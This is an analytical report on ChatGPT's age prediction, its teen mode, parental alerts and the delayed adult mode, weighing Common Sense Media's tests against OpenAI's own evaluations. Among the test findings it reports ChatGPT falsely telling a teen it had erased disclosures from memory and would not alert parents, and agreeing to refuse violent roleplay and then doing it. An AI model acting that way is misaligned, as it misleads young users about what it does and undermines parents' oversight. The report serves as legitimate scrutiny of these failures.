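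Vaishnavi J doubted that safety and privacy have to conflict as much as Altman assumed. She mentioned cryptographic proofs, which can let people show they are over 18 without revealing who they are, and software that estimates age on the user's device, so the data can stay there. Someone trustworthy has to issue the proof, and a model on a phone may have less data to work with. But these methods could reduce what OpenAI itself needs to know, and the company doesn't explain in its published accounts of age prediction why it chose a different approach.

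Not all digital-rights groups oppose OpenAI's critics in the states. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, praised Florida's lawsuit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which doesn't discuss age prediction. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent, a way to opt out and real limits on how much it collects. Even this privacy remedy would probably involve checking ages, because OpenAI could hardly apply it to minors alone without working out which users are minors.

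Alerts raise a different privacy problem, because a parent may be contributing to the teenager's distress. A 16-year-old might tell ChatGPT that he wants to die because his father beats him. OpenAI limits the details it shares, but even a bare warning would reveal to the father that his son had been talking to someone. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she favours alerts about eating disorders because involving the family is one of the most effective treatments for adolescents. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. Golin wanted OpenAI to test the alerts on a small group first to see whether they helped the teenagers.

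The boy in this example can protect himself by refusing to link his account. Fairplay and Florida consider that freedom a gap in protection, and both are right about some families. Altman originally promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any minor with suicidal thoughts, which would have closed the gap but exposed this boy. Calling the police could also frighten or endanger a teenager in crisis, and Torney asked how OpenAI would choose between a parent, the police and a crisis line. OpenAI's recent documents no longer mention its commitment to contact the authorities, so a teenager can't tell whether OpenAI might call them.

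#### Altman's comparison with doctors

Altman wanted conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. The exceptions he listed don't by themselves undermine the comparison, because a doctor may also break a confidence to save a life. But medical confidentiality binds the doctor, while the privilege Altman wanted would mainly bind courts and governments. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports that he wants to avoid having to give courts compromising data about users. Such a privilege wouldn't stop OpenAI from using conversations to estimate age. It also wouldn't stop OpenAI from training on them, which Florida says the default settings allow.

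The privilege still appears to be a proposal. Florida prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of a man who shot people at a university, then opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Even if the privilege had existed, Altman's exception for plans to harm others might have covered those logs.

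Altman promised security features to keep data private even from OpenAI's employees. Teenagers get less of that privacy because employees now read what the software flags. This is consistent with the post's exception for threats to life, but the software will sometimes flag private conversations in which nobody was in danger, and employees will read those too. OpenAI can argue that this is better than sending parents unchecked alarms, but it means the company can't offer those teenagers anything like a doctor's confidentiality.

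### Adult mode and the freedom Altman promised

Adults were supposed to get more freedom in return for being sorted by age. Before the post, OpenAI had been loosening ChatGPT's restrictions, a change 404 Media attributed to competition from less restricted models and a political shift against content moderation. In October 2025, Altman announced on X that adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica, which became known as adult mode. He again spoke of treating adult users like adults and wrote, "We are not the elected moral police of the world."

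Altman's announcement surprised his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing and AI only hours earlier. Altman also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, so freedom was not the only motive.

The council consists of eight researchers and other experts. When OpenAI briefed them on adult mode in January 2026, they reportedly opposed it unanimously. They warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

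Better age prediction would address only the warning about minors. Adults can become dependent on a chatbot too, and some OpenAI employees also worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme material and the loss of real relationships. The company also had trouble allowing erotica while reliably blocking scenarios involving children or a lack of consent. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* explains that the company planned to limit adult mode to text, but that doesn't address dependence, since people already form attachments to ChatGPT through text.

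OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in early 2026, delayed it several times, and in March postponed it indefinitely. It said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the decision, but insisted that the mode was still coming. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

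Adults who took Altman at his word have a fair complaint. When age prediction arrived in January 2026, adults misclassified as minors lost features they had been using, and the largest new freedom, erotica, never came. Some left or urged others to. The newsletter writer jayrtaylor recommended free and anonymous alternatives in *Now ChatGPT is Implementing "Age Verification"*. But OpenAI kept part of its promise, because the adult version still allows things that the teen version refuses. It was also reasonable to hold back erotica while the software was misclassifying too many minors as adults (about 12% at one stage, according to one report).

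Adult mode would make every error in age prediction more serious. Suppose the software correctly gives each of ten accounts a 30% chance of belonging to a minor, so on average three of the ten users are under 18. If OpenAI treats all ten as adults, those three can get erotica as well as whatever the adult version already allowed. If it treats all ten as minors, the seven adults lose more than before and have a stronger reason to show Persona their faces. Teenagers would also have a stronger reason to try to pass as adults, so the error rate might rise.

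OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. That defence is reasonable when the software is used to decide who gets a milder chatbot, but much weaker if it is also used to decide who gets erotica. OpenAI could require everyone who wants adult mode to verify their age, so that a wrong prediction alone wouldn't admit a minor. But adults would then have to hand over a selfie or a document for conversations that many would want to keep anonymous.

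Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the promise of adult freedom leaves adults with too little protection. He says the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults because they are profitable. This argument is unfair when applied to restrictions that many adults would resent, such as a ban on violent fiction. It is more persuasive when applied to a chatbot that implies it has feelings, since an adult who hasn't asked for a role-play loses little if ChatGPT stops doing that.

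### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no test will settle how much privacy an adult should give up to protect somebody else's child. But each side also relies on claims that people can check:

- **Whether OpenAI finds the minors.** Its whole plan depends on this, and so would a ban.
- **Whether the stricter rules hold in long or awkward conversations.** If they don't, a teenager whom OpenAI correctly identifies is still at risk, and adults have given up privacy for little.
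- **Whether alerts arrive.** Parents who wrongly believe that they will hear about a crisis may watch their children less closely.
- **What the errors cost adults.** This depends on how many are misplaced and how easily they can get the adult version back.

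## What tests show about the disputed points

### How many minors the software misses

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's summary of that report said about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the 12% figure without "at times", so it's unclear whether the rate was typical or limited to certain periods.

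If the 12% rate applied to all 100 million minors, the software would miss 12 million of them every week. That may be too high, because many teenagers give their real age when they join, so the software doesn't need to predict it. If 30 million (an invented number) had claimed to be adults, and the 12% applied only to them, the software would miss 3.6 million. Neither summary specifies which group OpenAI measured. OpenAI has also had months since March to refine the software.

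The other error, classifying adults as minors, affects a much larger group. Common Sense Media cites a company claim that ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. Roughly 900 million of them would be adults. The table uses error rates of 2% and 5% for this group, which are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Assumed share of adults misplaced | Misplaced adults | Minors correctly placed, if 12% are missed | Adults as a share of the under-18 experience |
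|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 million | 88 million | 17% |
| 5% | 45 million | 88 million | 34% |

Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, even a low error rate for adults misplaces a lot of them. For the same reason, Altman's rule about doubtful cases would restrict many adults. Suppose OpenAI now moves an account when the software estimates a 50% chance that its holder is a minor, and lowers that threshold to 30%. If the change halved the number of missed minors to 6 million and raised the share of misplaced adults from 2% to 5%, OpenAI would protect 6 million more teenagers and restrict 27 million more adults, or about 4.5 adults for each teenager. That could still be worth it, since a misplaced adult is mostly just annoyed and a missed minor could suffer much worse. But moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so OpenAI would need better evidence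 of its users' ages to reduce both.

Common Sense Media tested how readily the software moves an account to the under-18 experience. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved an account or asked a tester to verify their age.

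These accounts were too few to estimate an error rate from, and they were unusual. The software had only a week of use to judge from. The testers were imitating teenagers, all from the San Francisco Bay Area, and at least one account was paid, which might make its holder look older. The software might well identify a real 13-year-old with six months of history as a minor.

The test is much stronger evidence against OpenAI's promise about doubtful cases, because a new account whose holder claims to be 19 in one place and 13 in another is surely doubtful. OpenAI may have a practical reason for not treating the account that way, since every new adult user would start in the teen version if a short history were enough to create doubt. But that wouldn't explain ignoring a direct statement of age. The age-prediction software may analyze general topics and miss such statements, even though they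 are available to the model that writes the replies. A parent who reads a reply addressed to a 13-year-old would naturally assume that the teen protections were on.

### Whether the stricter rules hold

Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers in October 2025. It found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but had trouble keeping to its boundaries in long ones, especially when a teenager built an elaborate scenario. In November it gave ChatGPT's mental health support its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

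In 2026 its Youth AI Safety Institute ran a larger study comparing ChatGPT before (13 July to 17 August) and after (25 August to 28 September) the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period, mostly from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers sent these 201 prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account.

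| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT became better at referring teenagers to a trusted adult, which the Under-18 Principles emphasize, but worse at giving them a hotline number. The fall in "any crisis resource" is too small to mean much, at about six responses if testers sent each prompt once per period. On the same assumption, the fall in hotlines is about 20 responses. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Not every teenager who describes feeling depressed needs a hotline, but the suicide and self-harm prompts, which psychiatrists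 had picked out, do call for one.

The clinicians who reviewed the responses thought much of the advice was sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT generally refused to assist with self-harm or disordered eating. But before the launch, virtually all responses to the 201 prompts included at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, and afterwards only 13% did. The responses were also about half as long. Although the product had been redesigned for teenagers, its responses became harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matching prompts.

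It's not clear that ChatGPT for Teens caused these changes, because OpenAI also changed the underlying models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an OpenAI system card dated 6 August, announced new models to replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT midway through the "before" period. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September, during the "after" period. In OpenAI's tests on health questions, the new GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, which leaves less room for a hotline number. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its test design can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of a new model.

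Common Sense Media also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. This hardly affects the hotline figures, since anyone can see whether a response names a hotline, but it makes judgements about tone less certain. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. Such funding could make a tester too lenient on a funder or too harsh on its competitors. OpenAI saw a draft and could suggest factual corrections.

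#### OpenAI's own evaluations

The August system card contains OpenAI's first published evaluations against its standards for under-18s. OpenAI took difficult examples from real use of its products, including attempts to get around the rules, and scored how well each model followed the standards. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
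| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so it warns that the scores don't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. It also reports no statistically significant differences between the models. Two of the scores rose by 14 and 17 points, so the lack of significance suggests that those categories contain few examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further improvement, with Astra scoring higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories and gaining most in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities.

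OpenAI's self-harm score of 0.987 doesn't contradict Common Sense Media's findings, because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI checks whether a response breaks its rules for teenagers, while Common Sense Media checked whether a response included help that psychiatrists thought necessary. A reply that refuses a dangerous request and kindly suggests talking to a parent could pass OpenAI's test and still count as a missed referral in Common Sense Media's. The two sets of results mostly agree on what ChatGPT refuses.

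OpenAI's results for long conversations are less reassuring. OpenAI used simulated users to try to draw out bad responses over many messages, then measured the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. For self-harm, that share fell from 96.7% with the June model to 90.1% with its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users and would investigate the discrepancy. The simulations were deliberately hard and weren't specific to teenagers, but they do test the kind of long conversation Adam Raine had.

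#### Roleplay, friendship and homework

In the study's clearest success, ChatGPT refused every prompt that Common Sense Media classed as sexual or romantic roleplay, both before and after the launch. The refusals depended on recognizable romantic language, though. When a tester simply spoke as a jealous partner would, ChatGPT replied as the other partner. It also sometimes said it would not play out a violent scene and then did so, although the August rules bar first-person violent roleplay with minors even when it isn't graphic.

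The rules on emotional dependence had little visible effect. Testers used accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old to run 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, and the answers after the launch were mostly the same as before. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour, and it still told a tester whose friends thought she talked to it too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely did so when the risk was their attachment to ChatGPT.

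ChatGPT failed more seriously when a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget what they had said. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult, but it also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, which broke OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide harm.

The study also tested how easily a student could get around Study Mode, a question Torney and Radesky had raised. When the mode was off, ChatGPT suggested it in 91% of the 80 homework tests but completed the assignment in all of them. During Study Hours set by a parent, a teenager could leave the mode by deleting a short tag from the message box. Quiet hours were harder to get around, but a teenager could still do it by changing the device's time zone.

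In Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Torney argued that the new version doesn't act very differently from the old one, and that parents wouldn't realize this. The first claim is fair for friendship and homework, but less so for crisis responses, which changed a good deal, some for the better and some for the worse. Common Sense Media's overall rating went from "High Risk" in October 2025 to "Unacceptable Risk" a year later. This isn't evidence that ChatGPT got worse, because the 2026 rating combines two earlier assessments, one of which was already "Unacceptable", and uses tests that the earlier ones lacked.

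### Whether alerts arrive

In October 2025, Common Sense Media found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often reached parents more than 24 hours late. OpenAI now aims to send them within an hour.

For the 2026 study, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting any conversations. They played four teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. All the conversations contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert, within the hour or later.

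After reading a draft, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it added this to a help page. The delay could explain some of the failures, since a tester who began chatting right after linking an account would have finished before alerts were active. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. It stood by its conclusion but didn't say how many accounts were in each group. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that alerts also failed "well beyond that window". He works with the Institute, so this isn't independent confirmation.

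The delay would be a problem for families even if it explained every failure. A worried parent might link the accounts on the evening a child seems to be in trouble, and until the help page changed, that parent had no obvious way to know that alerts weren't working yet.

Alerts did arrive in the main study, where testers used the same accounts for weeks. There were four:

- **Before the launch**, one account sent 990 prompts, of which psychiatrists had judged 541 to warrant a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after.
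- **After the launch**, another account sent 450 prompts, including 251 that warranted a resource. The parent got two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject.

The later alerts arrived much faster, but there were too few to establish a typical delay. They didn't include the time of the conversation, and no more arrived when the testers kept discussing the same subjects. OpenAI might reasonably avoid sending a parent dozens of messages, but a parent who receives only one alert could conclude that the danger has passed.

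Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on weeks of troubling conversations than on the severity of any one of them. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then discloses a crisis for the first time might not trigger an alert. The inference is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories and had also been linked for much longer than the new ones, so either difference could be responsible. OpenAI's human reviewers may also have rejected some conversations that the software flagged. A better test would introduce a crisis on accounts that had been linked for weeks and used only for schoolwork.

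Common Sense Media found that some AI mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. ChatGPT has far more users, so reviewing flagged conversations that quickly would be harder for OpenAI. Teenagers also need to know whether their parents will be alerted. On 17 September, ChatGPT told a tester using a linked 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact the parents, although alerts were turned on. A teenager who believed that might disclose more than they otherwise would, and feel betrayed when an alert went out.

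### What errors cost adults

The evidence that adults are being misclassified as minors is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, published around the time of the January 2026 rollout, reported that ChatGPT had put "more than a few" adult subscribers in the under-18 experience. The problem began when OpenAI started testing the software a couple of months earlier. TechRadar suggested that new accounts, late-night use or questions on subjects that interest teenagers might be responsible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that any of these caused a particular mistake.

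Complaints can't show what share of adults are wrongly placed in the teen version. Adults who never ask for anything it restricts may not notice they are in it, while those who notice and are angry are the most likely to post about it. The complaints are therefore consistent with the 2% rate used in the earlier calculation, with 5%, or with a much lower rate.

Several people objected less to the restrictions than to having to prove their age. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. TechRadar reported that Persona tells OpenAI only whether the user is an adult. According to OpenAI's November help page, Persona also shares a date of birth or an age estimate, so an adult who verified their age based on the earlier description may have shared more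 than they expected.

Suppose the software mistakes 2% of adults for teenagers and half of those adults verify their age. Persona would have to check nine million people, and another nine million would stay on the version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers. Some of the people who stayed wouldn't care, and some might have no way to verify.

The software restricted paying adults in January, and in September it failed to restrict accounts whose holders had written that they were 13. OpenAI may have raised its threshold for restricting accounts in between, perhaps because of the complaints, which would have meant restricting fewer adults but missing more minors. Or the signals may be too weak to reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old, in which case both kinds of error will continue wherever OpenAI sets the threshold. Published error rates for both minors and adults, from the same version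 of the software, would show which explanation is right.
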